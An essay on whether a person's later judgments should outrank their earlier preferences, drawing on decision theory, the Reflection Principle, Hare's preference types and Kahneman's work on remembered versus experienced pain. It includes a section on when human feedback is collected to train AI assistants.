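# Whether a person's later self has authority over their earlier preferences

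## What does it mean for a later self to have authority?

A person may come to regret getting something they badly wanted, or be glad a few years later of a change they dreaded. When their earlier and later judgments disagree, anyone who wants to do well by them has to decide which one counts. Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem in work on prudence, well-being and rational choice. The terms "earlier self" and "later self" refer to one person at two times, with the beliefs and values they hold at each, though Derek Parfit and others have argued that the tie between the two selves comes in degrees.

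Take Ruth, who is thirty-five and rents a flat above a bar, ten minutes from most of her friends. She wants a cottage with a garden, an hour away by train. She talks it over with an adviser, buys the cottage, and gets the quiet, the vegetables and the evenings to herself that she wanted. Two years later she tells the adviser that she should have stayed in the flat.

Even if the adviser had known in advance that Ruth would say this, they would have needed to know more before deciding what to recommend. They would have needed to know why she was going to change her mind, and whether the advice should serve Ruth as she was when she asked for it or the later Ruth who would live with the result.

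### Why the later judgment differs

One possibility is that Ruth has learned something. Six months after she moved, the railway company cut the morning train, which lengthened her journey from one hour to two. She cares about the same things as before, and she would not have moved if she had known this would happen.

She may instead have learned nothing surprising, but changed in how much things matter to her. She knew she would miss her friends' dinners, and at thirty-five she thought solitude was worth it, but at thirty-seven she no longer does. Value change is this kind of change in what a person ultimately cares about. In *Prudence* (1980), Bricker describes a man who reaches every goal he set himself in his youth, then looks back on all of it in old age with disgust and regret. The example is hard partly because the old man may have realized that his youthful goals were never worthwhile,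 or may simply have come to care about other things, and his disgust would feel much the same to him either way.

Ruth may also not have changed in any lasting way. She may have said it on a February night when the boiler had failed, and by April she would take it back. Or she may remember the flat but have forgotten the bar. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes a passing state like this. At one o'clock a man wants to spend five minutes on social media. Once he has logged on he wants thirty, and after he logs off he again thinks five would have been best. Most people side with his judgment before and after. Pettigrew suggests this may be because he wants thirty minutes so briefly, and only while he is logged on. People are much less ready to dismiss the changed values of someone who has become a parent.

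Decision theory has a vocabulary that keeps these cases apart, and Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, sets it out. A preference is a ranking of one option above another. A utility is a number that measures how much a person values an outcome, all things considered. A credence is a person's degree of confidence that something is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the standard theory, a person rates an act *a* by taking each state *s* the world might be in, multiplying the utility of doing *a* in that state by the credence that the state will hold if they do *a*, and adding up:

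$$V(a) = \sum_{s} P(s \,\|\, a)\, U(a \,\&\, s)$$

Ruth's case can be illustrated with invented numbers. In the spring when she buys, she assigns a utility of 10 to the cottage with a morning train, 2 to the cottage without one, and 6 to the flat. Her credence that the train will survive is 0.8, so the cottage's expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, well above the flat's 6. When the railway company cuts the train, her credence that it will survive drops to 0, the cottage's expected utility falls to 2, and she prefers the flat.

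Now leave the train running and change her utilities instead, to 5 for the cottage with a train and 7 for the flat. She again prefers the flat. The reversal looks identical from outside, and a listener who hears only "I should have stayed" cannot tell which of the two has happened. (The numbers carry less than they seem to. Doubling all of one self's utilities, or adding ten to each, would leave her choices as they were, so a 10 in spring and a 5 two years later do not mean that Ruth once valued the cottage twice as much.)

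The cases are not always easy to tell apart. Pettigrew considers someone who prefers a rollercoaster to a vintage steam train at twenty and the steam train at ninety. We can describe this as a change in values, or we can say that the person has always wanted physical pleasure and only their body has changed. Ruth's case would be similar if she had hurt her back and could no longer dig. Some theorists would say that the underlying desire stays the same in every apparent change of preference. Pettigrew doubts that this works for something like adopting a child, where it is hard to name one thing the person wanted throughout. That doubt seems right, so an adviser cannot assume that better forecasts would resolve every such disagreement.

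### Knowing better and having a say

The word "authority" covers two claims. A person has evidential authority when they have a claim to deference because they know more, or reason better, about the matter being judged. A person has standing when they have a claim to be counted, or to decide, that does not depend on knowing more, for example because the life or body at stake is now their own. Ruth's future neighbour, who has caught the morning train for twenty years, has evidential authority about the train but no standing in whether Ruth buys the cottage.

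The same split can occur within one life. Suppose that Ruth, two years on, wants to move back above the bar. The earlier Ruth, who lay awake until two and wrote angry letters to the council, is the better witness to how bad the noise was. The later Ruth has only a faded memory of it, and if she is sensible she will reread the letters. The earlier self has the evidential authority on this one matter, but hardly anyone would think this entitles her to decide where Ruth sleeps next year. The later Ruth is the one who will be sleeping there, so the decision is hers even though she is currently the worse judge of the noise.

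When Ruth bought the place that spring, she had the standing to decide, since the savings and the signature were hers, but she knew little about the train. Her later self would know all about it but was not there to sign or refuse. Philosophers disagree about whether the later Ruth nonetheless had a claim to be counted, as the person who would have to live there, and about whether a past self keeps any claim once its time is over.

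The reason for a change of mind affects how much evidential authority the later judgment has, but not the person's right to act on it. If Ruth changed her mind because of the train, her later judgment clearly has evidential authority. If she changed it because she stopped caring for solitude, she may have learned nothing new. Her later judgment is then better informed only if people can be right or wrong about how much solitude is worth, and she has become better at judging it. If she changed her mind because she was cold and miserable one February night, her judgment is poor evidence even of what she will think in spring. She still has the right to sell the house that night, although a decent adviser would ask her to wait until the next day.

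### Wanting now and wanting then

The Oxford moral philosopher R. M. Hare sorted preferences in *Moral Thinking* (1981) by when a person holds them and what time they are about. A now-for-now preference is one I have now about the present. A then-for-then preference is one I will have at a later time about that later time. A now-for-then preference is one I have now about the later time. *Logic, Fact and Representation*, a study of Hare's moral philosophy, illustrates them with a smoker at a desk who wants a cigarette now, knows he will want another in an hour or so, and wishes now that he will have the willpower to refuse that one.

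The smoker's desire for a cigarette now can compete with the desire he will have for one in an hour, say if there is only one left in the packet, but the two do not contradict each other, because they concern different moments. Nor does wanting a cigarette now contradict wanting to refuse one later. But his now-for-then preference to refuse the cigarette an hour from now contradicts his then-for-then preference to smoke it, because no course of events can satisfy both. Ruth's preferences conflict in the same way if in the spring she wanted to be living in the country at thirty-seven, and at thirty-seven she wants to be living in town.

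Hare's three names leave out a fourth combination of the two dates, a preference held later about the earlier time. "I should have stayed in the flat" is an example. It conflicts directly with what Ruth wanted in the spring for that spring, since both concern the same purchase. Her complaint may therefore conflate a verdict on the choice she made with a report that she dislikes her current life. These are different, since someone can dislike where they are living and still think they were right to try it.

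Hare proposed a "requirement of prudence" for conflicts like the smoker's. It requires a person to maximise the satisfaction of now-for-now and then-for-then preferences, so a now-for-then preference yields whenever it conflicts with what the person will want when the time comes. If the rule is applied strictly, the smoker's present resolve counts for nothing in itself, though the wishes of the sick man he may become still count. Hare offered the rule as a simplifying assumption, partly to avoid deciding whether a preference should weigh more because it has lasted longer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he still believed that a full account would give weight to all preferences, which makes it hard to see how his theory could permanently exclude now-for-then ones.

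*Logic, Fact and Representation* accepts Persson's objection that the rule can recommend the opposite of prudence. Whether I should defer to a later preference depends on why it differs from my present one. I should defer if I expect my preference to change because I will have a better grasp of the facts, but not if I expect it to change because I will be confused or have lost sight of things I now see. Hare could answer that confused preferences do not count. But his test for a confused preference is whether it would survive exposure to logic and the facts, and a preference that would fail this test in me today might pass it in the person I become.

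Foreseeing the later preference does not remove the difficulty either. Hare held that if I fully know what I would prefer in some imagined situation, I must now have a matching preference about that situation. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, raises the case of a sadistic disposition. If I had one, I would want to cause pain, but knowing this does not make me now want to cause pain even in that situation.

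Some of these conflicts dissolve when the earlier self learns that its preference will change. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007) separates desires that are conditional on their own persistence from desires that are not. Many people want to be married later only if they will still want it then. If Ruth wants her garden in that way and learns that she will tire of it, she no longer has a reason to insist on having it. Ideals are not conditional in this way. Bykvist wants to be honest in the future, even if by then he has become dishonest and stopped caring. If an adviser told him that he would lose interest in honesty, that would give him no reason to want it less now. So the conflicts that remain after full disclosure will tend to be the ones where the earlier self holds an ideal, which are also the ones where it loses most by giving way.

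### When to ask for a rating

Developers of AI systems run into the same problem when they collect people's opinions of what a system has told them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a company first trains a language model on a large body of text. People then compare or rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the company adjusts the first model so that its answers score well with the second. Companies now train on other material too, but human feedback "continues to play a central role", as Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) put it in *Who's in Charge?*

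Most such ratings are immediate feedback, which the person gives at the end of the conversation, before its consequences are known. A hindsight label is a judgment that the person gives after the consequences are known or someone has simulated them, and that developers then use to train the system. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with this kind of training and gives the example of a shopper who is pleased with a chatbot's optimistic advice and later regrets the purchase.

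People sometimes revise their ratings of chatbot conversations. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser extension that asks people to rate a conversation when it ends, and again when the extension detects a related event, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about travel. Over two weeks, the extension captured 182 conversations from eight participants, who gave follow-up ratings for 71 of them. When participants changed how much they trusted an answer, they mostly trusted it less, and they attributed this to checking outside sources or going back over their options rather than to the passage of time. Eight people are too few to show how common this is. Their explanations suggest that they were responding to new information, though two weeks is a short time for anyone's values to change. The researchers state that the extension does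 not determine which rating is correct.

Other regrets sound less like discoveries about the facts. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude in which users risked forming distorted beliefs or handing over value judgments and personal decisions to the assistant. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. The researchers also found users who had sent messages Claude drafted for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". They were objecting that the message was not theirs, rather than that Claude had got a fact wrong, and the user who mentioned intuition was siding with a still earlier self, the one who had it. The study looked at single transcripts, so it cannot show whether the same people approved first and regretted it later. Sharma and colleagues leave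 open whether the high ratings show that short-term preferences are a flawed guide or reflect a robust wish to defer.

If Ruth's adviser had been a chatbot, its developer could have asked for her rating at different times. In the spring, she would have been guessing about the train. After six months she would have known about it, and after two years she might also have cared about different things. Waiting brings in more information but also gives values more time to change, and a thumbs-down doesn't show the reason for it. Whoever chooses when to ask therefore partly decides which Ruth the system will learn to please. In Liang and colleagues' formal model, the user has a single fixed set of preferences, so a shopper's verdict can change only because the shopper's beliefs about the purchase have changed.

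## Is a later judgment better because it rests on more evidence?

When someone changes their mind only because they have learned something, the case for listening to the later self is very strong. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, makes this case with the example of a friend who starts out with the same beliefs and desires as you, then learns something you don't know. He may not tell you what it is, but he may advise you how to act, and surely you should take his advice. A future self who still wants what you want and has learned more is in the same position, so you should trust her assessment too.

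The later Ruth, who has lost her morning train, is a friend of this kind to the earlier Ruth, who is about to buy the cottage. But the earlier Ruth can't consult her in the spring, and can only ask what she expects her later self to think. Philosophers have worked out in some detail how that expectation should affect what she thinks now.

### Today's opinion and tomorrow's

The usual starting point is the Reflection Principle. Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, defends it against critics of a version he had published eleven years earlier. According to the principle, a person's credence in something today should equal the credence they expect to have in it at any later time. "Expect" has its mathematical sense here: take each credence they might end up with, multiply it by how likely they now think it is, and add up. With *P* for credence today and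 *P*ₜ for credence at the later time *t*, this gives

$$P(A) = \sum_{x} x \cdot P\big(P_t(A) = x\big)$$

Pettigrew uses the example of rain on Saturday. If I am certain that tomorrow I will be 70% confident of rain, I should be 70% confident today. If I think I am equally likely to be 60% or 70% confident tomorrow, I should be 65% confident today.

Van Fraassen argues for the principle by imagining a weather forecaster who gives one forecast in the evening and another the next morning, using data gathered overnight. One evening he puts the chance of rain at 50%. A listener who has read the forecaster's training manual works out that, whatever data come in overnight, his procedures will bring the figure below 20% by morning. The evening forecast is clearly flawed, because anyone deciding that evening about an umbrella wants the best available estimate of what the forecaster will say in the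 morning, and his own methods guarantee that 50% is not that estimate.

For an ideal learner, the principle follows from probability theory. Suppose Ruth is certain that she will update her credences by conditionalising, which means that when she learns some evidence, she adopts the credence she already had on the supposition that the evidence was true. In the spring, her credence that the train will survive is 0.8. The railway company publishes its accounts in June, and she thinks good and bad accounts are equally likely. Good accounts would raise her credence to 0.95, and bad ones would lower it to 0.65. The average of these is 0.8, the same as her credence in the spring. If the average were lower, her spring credence would already be too high.

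Someone who expects only to learn therefore can't be certain which way the learning will move them. Ruth might think her confidence will probably rise a little, with a small chance that it will fall a lot, but if she were certain it would rise, she should already have raised it. So when people know in advance which way their minds will change, either they have evidence they haven't yet used or the change will come from something other than evidence.

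### Treating values as beliefs

None of this applies to Ruth if she has simply stopped caring for solitude. It would apply only if she too had changed her mind about how things are. An objectivist, in Pettigrew's sense, thinks there is one correct measure of how valuable each outcome is, and that a person's values are only their best estimate of it. A subjectivist denies that people's values are estimates of anything.

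Pettigrew names Ralph Wedgwood as a defender of something like the objectivist view. In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood argues that rational choices maximise expected objective goodness, whereas on the more familiar theory they maximise a measure of the person's preferences. He also mentions an objection he has made elsewhere, that if we can resist our preferences, it is unclear what authority they have over what we should do.

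The objectivist treats a person's utility for an outcome as an average. Each candidate *OU* for the true measure of value counts in proportion to the person's credence that it is the true one:

$$U(a \,\&\, s) = \sum_{OU} P(OU \,\|\, a)\; OU(a \,\&\, s)$$

On this view, new parents who say that holding their baby taught them how much family matters may be describing the change accurately. Ruth at thirty-seven has revised her opinion of solitude in the same way she might revise her opinion of the train.

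If that is right, the Reflection Principle applies to values as well. Pettigrew proves that a person's evaluation of any act today will then equal the evaluation they expect to give it later, where each *P*ᵢ is a set of credences they might come to have and *V*ᵢ is the evaluation that goes with it:

$$V(a) = \sum_{i} P(P_i \,\|\, a)\; V_i(a)$$

The proof needs one further assumption, which he calls the Independence Principle. Given that a person performs a particular act, their credences about the state of the world must not depend on which measure of value is true. Ruth's confidence in the train, for instance, can't depend on whether solitude is really worth having. This matters because an expected value multiplies a credence about the world by a credence about value, while the Reflection Principle applies to the person's credence in the two together. Independence makes that joint credence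 equal to the product, and it must hold for the later selves as well as the present one. The assumption looks harmless in the case of trains, but it would fail for someone who believed that a just god arranges events, since they would treat facts about what is good as evidence about what will happen.

Pettigrew's example is Effie, who is twenty and indifferent about joining the army. She has noticed that people's values settle during their twenties, and she knows that by thirty she will feel strongly one way or the other. She thinks she is equally likely to end up for or against joining, and that enlisting won't affect which. On the objectivist's reading, she is unsure whether an army career is worth 9 or 1, and certain that civilian life is worth 5. At twenty she therefore values enlisting at 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5. If she comes to admire soldiering, her credence that an army career is worth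 9 rises to 0.9, and she values enlisting at 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2. If she comes to dislike it, that credence falls to 0.1 and she values enlisting at 1.8.

| | Credence that an army career is worth 9 | Value of enlisting | Value of civilian life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effie at twenty | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Effie at thirty, if she admires soldiering | 0.9 | 8.2 | 5 |
| Effie at thirty, if she dislikes it | 0.1 | 1.8 | 5 |

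The average of 8.2 and 1.8 is 5, so it makes no difference whether Effie consults her present values or the ones she expects to have. (The 2018 draft of the book prints 1.8 and 8.2 as the later values of civilian life, but its own figures give 5 both times. The average is the same.)

The agreement holds only on average, because at thirty Effie will not be indifferent between enlisting and staying a civilian. If the army let her postpone the decision without penalty, an objectivist would tell her to wait. She would then enlist if she had come to admire soldiering and stay a civilian if she hadn't. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × 8.2 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.6 to her now, compared with 5 for choosing today. For the objectivist, the extra 1.6 measures how much better the later Effie will be at judging what an army career is worth.

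### When the later self is not better informed

The argument for trusting the later judgment assumes that the later self has learned something and lost nothing. Pettigrew gives an example where this assumption fails. A man who has just eaten magic mushrooms knows from experience that in ten minutes he will be almost certain he is floating in outer space, but this gives him no reason to believe it now.

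Forgetting causes the same problem without any drugs. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) retells an example from William Talbott in which you are eating spaghetti and know that you will eventually forget this dinner. You will remember only that you have spaghetti about one night in ten, so your later credence that you had it tonight will be 10%. You shouldn't lower your credence to 10% now, while you are eating it.

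In a less fanciful example from Briggs, an agnostic is considering a doctorate at a university where all the professors think that people may choose what to believe. She is 90% confident that she will come to believe in God if she goes there. Whether she should treat this as evidence that God exists depends on how she thinks the university would change her. It might make her sensitive to evidence she had been missing, lower her standards, or do some of each. Changes of value are often like this, and a person who has been through one may find it hard to tell which happened.

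Van Fraassen defends the original principle against such cases. He argues that if I foresee that something will push me towards an opinion for bad reasons, I can resolve not to give in, and my integrity as a thinker commits me to trying. If the push will be too strong to resist, what I say then will no longer be my opinion, any more than what I say in my sleep is. He thinks that if I will forget what I ate on a particular day, I should later have no definite opinion about it, which would satisfy the principle because having no definite opinion rules nothing out. This reply may save the principle as a standard for rational thinkers, but an adviser still has to decide which of a client's later states count as opinions worth having.

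The hardest case for the objectivist is Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities once he retires. He would like to accept the offer, which is binding, but he knows that by the time he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. On the objectivist's account, he is now fairly confident that giving to charity is the more valuable option, and he knows that this confidence will fall. He therefore violates the Reflection Principle today. To comply, he would have to adopt his retired self's view now and decline the offer. Pettigrew thinks that our natural reaction is to let him keep his present view and accept, since he apparently won't learn anything that would explain the change.

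That reaction may come partly from our liking for charity. In the published book, the retired Fernando wants the money for portraits of himself and his pets, which makes it even easier to side against him. *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (Burri, 2022) reverses the case. Fernanda wants the portraits now, and knows that when she retires she would rather give the money to charity. Her change of mind is just as predictable as Fernando's, but Burri thinks it at least reasonable to side with the later Fernanda, because her values will be morally better. So a predictable change is a sign that something besides new evidence is at work, but we can't infer from it which self to trust.

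### Partial trust

Pettigrew then considers a weaker principle, which requires me to defer to my later credences only if I know that they will be rational and that I will have reached them from my present ones by a rational process. This gives the right answer about the mushrooms. It also allows Fernando to sign up for the charity scheme, provided his later change of heart is irrational.

He argues that even this weaker principle is too strong. Suppose that the evidence about whether the stock market will crash permits any credence between 0.44 and 0.47, and that I know I will drift from 0.45 to 0.46 over the next two hours without learning anything. Every step is rational, so the principle would require me to move to 0.46 immediately. But my later self will have the same evidence I have now, so I have no reason to prefer her credence. Philosophers who think that a body of evidence never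 permits more than one credence in a claim will reject the example.

Values may drift in the same way. Fernando's partner Franklin would rather support health charities than educational ones, but he expects to prefer educational ones by the time he retires, as many of his relatives did. He considers both rankings reasonable, so he needn't adopt the second one now just because it will come later.

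Pettigrew keeps the theorem of probability theory that my credence today should equal the average of the credences I would have if I *learned* what my later self thinks. How far learning this should change my credence is a separate matter, which depends on how reliable my later self is. He shows this with an example adapted from Titelbaum and Kopec, in which ten selves, my present one and nine future ones, judge the same claim on the same evidence but reason differently. Nine of the ten always agree and are right, but nobody can predict which one will be wrong, so each self is right 90% of the time.

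Suppose that exactly one of my ten selves, today's and nine future ones, is wrong about a claim. Today I judge the claim true and am 90% confident. Then I learn the verdict of one future self, chosen at random. If she agrees with me, we must both be right, and I should become certain. If she disagrees, one of us is the dissenter. The probability that I am right and picked the one dissenter among the nine is 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1. The probability that I am the dissenter, in which case any future self would have disagreed with me, is also 0.1. These are equally likely, so my confidence should drop to 50%. Her own credence in the claim is 90% if she agrees and 10% if she disagrees, so I should not simply adopt her view in either case.

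Briggs offers a general formula for adjustments of this kind. The full Reflection Principle holds, given some idealising assumptions, for anyone who is certain that they will conditionalise and that whatever evidence they update on will be true. Few people can be certain of either, so everyone else needs a correction:

$$P\big(A \mid P_t(A) = r\big) = r - D_r$$

Here *D*ᵣ is the amount by which you expect a later credence of *r* to exceed what true evidence, properly weighed, would support. Suppose a magician will tell you how a fair coin landed. You are 90% certain that he knows, but he is so persuasive that you will believe him completely either way. If you learn now that you are going to be certain of heads, you should be 95% confident of heads, because there is a 90% chance that he knows and a 5% chance that he is guessing and happens to be right. The correction *D*ᵣ is therefore 0.05.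 For a drug that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms, the correction removes all the confidence the drug adds, so you should stay as doubtful as you were.

An adviser could likewise take Ruth's complaint on that February night seriously but give it somewhat less weight because the boiler was broken.

### Desires that change without evidence

Arntzenius applies the idea of reflection to desires directly. If Des(*X*) is how desirable something is to a person, all things considered, then its desirability now should equal the desirability they expect it to have for them later:

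$$\mathrm{Des}_{t_1}(X) = E_{t_1}\big(\mathrm{Des}_{t_2}(X)\big)$$

He calls this Desire Reflection. It allows tastes to change, so I may prefer bananas to oranges today and know that tomorrow I will prefer oranges. But I would violate Desire Reflection if I now wanted a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning I would want an orange for that lunch. In Hare's terms, my now-for-then preference would conflict with my then-for-then preference.

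People who violate the principle seem easy to exploit. Suppose a stall will bring you orange juice in two days unless you change the order. Today you would pay ten cents to switch to coffee, and tomorrow you will pay ten cents to switch back. The stallholder makes twenty cents and you get the juice you would have had anyway. Arntzenius concedes that you could predict this and refuse the first trade, though he still finds such foreseeable reversals worrying. The example shows two selves working against each other, but it gives no reason for either to yield to the other.

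For his work on the foundations of decision theory, Arntzenius needs only Weak Desire Reflection, the demand that nobody should come to violate the principle merely by conditionalising on evidence. The story of the better-informed friend supports only this weaker demand. The friend's advice is worth taking because of what he has learned. If he had also come to want different things from you, you could no longer assume that his advice was right for you. The blog post *Desire Reflection* sketches a proof that reflection for desires follows from reflection for beliefs when the later self has only learned something and responded rationally.

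Whether this helps with a change of values depends on whether objectivism is true. Many philosophers believe that David Lewis refuted a closely related thesis, that a rational person desires something exactly as much as they expect it to be good. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) argues that Lewis relied on a condition inconsistent with the decision theory he assumed, but it also refutes the versions of the thesis that allow only two levels of goodness.

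Pettigrew's own objection is that objectivism requires far too many facts. He accepts that some things are objectively worse than others, as the destruction of the world is worse than a scratched finger. But the theorem works only if there is also a fact about whether a life among books is better than a life in nature, and exactly how much better. That seems very hard to believe. It is easier to believe that people sometimes discover that a particular thing they valued was worthless, as may have happened to Bricker's old man.

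If values are not estimates of anything, taking account of someone's values is different from taking account of their beliefs. Pettigrew imagines choosing on behalf of a group. If the members all want the same things but hold different beliefs, he can ask what everyone thinks, revise his own beliefs in response and act on the result. A member might say that their own beliefs would have been a better guide, but they couldn't say that he had treated them unfairly. They could say that if the members wanted different things and he noted their wishes but acted on his own. He thinks the same is true among the selves of one person, and proposes giving each self's utilities some weight in the decision. The later Ruth, who no longer likes solitude, could also complain of unfairness, and her complaint would be a claim to standing.

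A later date is therefore only a rough sign that a judgment is better informed, and an adviser can often check the particular case. Ruth's adviser could look back at what she said that spring and see that she would not have bought the cottage if someone had told her about the train. In the version where the trains keep running, no such news would have changed her mind, since she had already allowed for missing her friends. An objectivist might say that she had yet to find out what solitude was worth, and that she could not have learned this by being told in advance. But then the objectivist needs a reason to think that two years of evenings alone made her a better judge of solitude, when they might just as easily have worn her down.

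## Should memories of an experience outrank the experience itself?

Ruth's verdict on her two years at the cottage also depends on how she remembers them. She has spent about seven hundred evenings there and can probably recall a few dozen. When people look back on a period like this, they tend to judge it by a few moments and pay little attention to how long it lasted. So the later self is often less reliable than the earlier self about how an experience felt.

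The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described the problem in terms of two selves. The experiencing self lives through each moment and can answer "Does it hurt?" The remembering self evaluates the episode afterwards and answers "How was it?" Kahneman and Riis, in *Living, and thinking about it*, estimate that a waking day contains about 20,000 moments, nearly all of which are forgotten. The two selves are ways one person can assess their own life, and they needn't be years apart like Ruth at thirty-five and Ruth at thirty-seven, since a dental patient starts answering as a remembering self as soon as the drilling ends.

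### Adding up the moments

Researchers can get around memory by asking people how they feel while an experience is going on. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, set out a theory of how to combine such reports into a score for the whole episode. In its simplest form, the score is the sum of the person's feelings over time. If *u*(*t*) is how good or bad they feel at time *t*, and the episode lasts from 0 to *T*, then

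$$U_{\text{total}} = \int_0^T u(t)\, dt$$

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) use the example of a course of painful daily injections to argue for judging an episode by adding up the pain of each moment. If every injection hurts equally, nine are worse than seven by the pain of two injections. More generally, an extra period of misery must make an episode worse.

The method makes the strong assumptions that people can place a headache and a pang of guilt on the same scale, that every moment carries the same weight, and that the order of the feelings makes no difference. Kahneman and Riis allow that the order of events matters. Tennis is less fun straight after a heavy lunch, but a player's ratings during the game would already reflect that.

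People's own summaries follow a different pattern, the peak-end rule. Their overall rating of an unpleasant episode comes close to the average of how they felt at its worst moment and at its end:

$$U_{\text{remembered}} \approx \frac{u_{\text{worst}} + u(T)}{2}$$

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an earlier study in which the two scores conflict. Participants saw discomfort ratings, from 0 to 10, that someone had supposedly given every five minutes during an unpleasant experience such as loud drilling.

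| | Ratings | Sum | Average of worst and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter episode | 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 8 |
| Longer episode | 2, 5, 8, 4 | 19 | 6 |

The longer episode repeats the shorter one and adds five minutes of discomfort at the end, yet participants judged it much less unpleasant. Across all the episodes in the study, the worst and last ratings accounted for 94% of the variation in people's judgments, and duration added another 3%. Participants had just seen the ratings they were judging, so forgetting is unlikely to explain the result.

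### Choosing more pain

Kahneman and colleagues then tested whether people would choose more pain for themselves. Thirty-two male students held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for sixty seconds. In a separate trial they did the same with the other hand, but kept it in for another thirty seconds while the water slowly warmed to 15°C. The extra thirty seconds still hurt, though less for most of them. When the students had to pick one trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 picked the longer one. In a second run, 24 of 37 people picked the longer trial without having rated their discomfort during either one.

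Most of the students said the longer trial had caused less discomfort overall, which can't have been true. Yet 17 of them knew that it had lasted longer. The researchers doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after sixty seconds would have left a hand in the warming water, and they call the choice a mistake.

In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) tried a similar approach with 682 patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. For a random half of them, the doctor left the tip of the tube resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out. These patients had less pain in the final minutes (1.7 against 2.5 on a ten-point scale) and remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant (4.4 against 4.9). Over about five years, 53% of them returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others. That difference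 was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the patients' medical history and test results.

The trial is weaker evidence than the cold-water experiment that people prefer more pain. The modified procedure's gentler ending improved patients' memory of it, but these patients had not clearly suffered more than the others. Their procedure lasted less than a minute longer on average, and its average pain was slightly lower. Multiplying average pain by average duration gives about 97 for the modified procedure and 99 for the usual one.

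In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) pooled 174 samples and found that the peak-end effect is large, and stronger than the effect of duration. The average of a person's feelings over the whole episode predicted their later rating about as well as the peak and end did. Memory may therefore be a fair guide to an experience's average unpleasantness but a poor guide to the total, which also depends on how long the experience lasted.

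In *More pain or less?*, Broome (1996) takes up the problem this creates for doctors. A doctor who prolongs a painful procedure but eases the pain at the end may cause more pain, yet leave the patient thinking the procedure was less bad. Kahneman and colleagues expect that few patients would agree to this in advance if a better memory were the only benefit, but that most patients who had been through both versions would choose the longer one again. The later self's preference would be based on experience, which usually counts in its favour, but it would come from a faulty way of evaluating that experience. Kahneman and colleagues left open which preference should have authority.

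### Is a life worth the sum of its moments?

In *Objective happiness* (Kahneman 1999), Kahneman initially proposed valuing an episode by the total of how it felt from moment to moment. He treated people's later evaluations as biased estimates of that total, and he wanted governments to aim at raising it instead of people's satisfaction with their lives. Kahneman and Riis describe a music lover who hears a long symphony on a disc with a scratch near the end and complains that the noise ruined the experience. They reply that it ruined only the memory, since the listener had already enjoyed half an hour of music.

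The philosopher David Velleman argues in *Well-Being and Time* that the sum of a life's momentary well-being is the wrong measure of its value, however accurately someone measures it. He imagines two lives with equal sums. One begins in deprivation and rises to success and a peaceful retirement, and the other begins happily and slides into misery. He thinks most people would call the first life better. He also points out that if a life's value were a sum, a happy childhood would secure part of it in advance, so a reader a few chapters into a biography could already put a lower limit on how badly the life might turn out, which is not how people read biographies.

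Velleman thinks giving extra weight to the later years doesn't solve this, because what matters is how events are connected. If a politician wins office after years of struggle, the struggle contributed to his success. If he wins the lottery instead and retires, he may be just as well off from day to day, but his efforts contributed nothing to it. Similarly, ten troubled years of marriage may lead to a happier marriage with the same person, or end in divorce and a happy second marriage. Even if both lives are equally good at every moment, Velleman prefers the one in which the troubled years became the foundation of the later happiness.

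Kahneman and Riis don't share the intuition that an improving life is better than a declining one. If they knew only that a sixty-year-old woman had been much happier in one decade than in another, they would see no compelling reason to care which came first. Velleman could agree about a case with so little detail, because his claim concerns what the woman was doing in those decades and how one led to the other. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, also finds the intuition plausible, but thinks that what we should learn from it depends on what explains it.

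*A new well-being atomism* defends the idea that a life's value depends only on the value of its moments, arguing that a richer account of momentary well-being can capture what the critics find missing. But if a moment's value includes more than how it felt, adding up ratings of pleasure and pain won't measure it, so this defence doesn't obviously help Kahneman.

Velleman's argument gives little support to the students who chose the longer trial. Thirty seconds of slightly warmer water did not give the first sixty any new meaning, and none of the students mentioned an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile. The argument better supports the judgment of someone looking back on a hard decade, who can see results they couldn't see at the time.

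### Judging the past

Alexandrova (2005), in *Subjective Well-Being and Kahneman's 'Objective Happiness'*, takes the evidence about memory seriously, but points out that people looking back do more than estimate how they felt. Someone who was elated by a rival's failure may later be ashamed and decide it wasn't really happiness. A mountaineer may count a gruelling expedition among the best times of their life because they love mountains, whatever their hourly ratings would have been. A woman may discover that the partner she was happy with had been using her, and reconsider whether those years went well.

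Kahneman could reply that the shame is itself unpleasant, so it already lowers the total. Alexandrova answers that this misses the ashamed person's claim that they were not happy *then*. Psychologists often justify asking people how their lives are going by saying that each person is the best judge of their own well-being. Alexandrova argues that it would be arbitrary to accept this and then stop people from using what they learned later, or to insist that every hour counts equally when they disagree.

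Some of her examples are stronger than others. The deceived woman has learned a fact about those years, so her later judgment has evidential authority, like Ruth's about the train. The person who gloated has learned nothing about how gloating felt, and could just as well say "I was happy, and I shouldn't have been." Alexandrova accepts that nobody can change how a past moment felt. She also allows that the sum of moments may be the right measure for something like a colonoscopy, where avoiding unnecessary pain may matter most.

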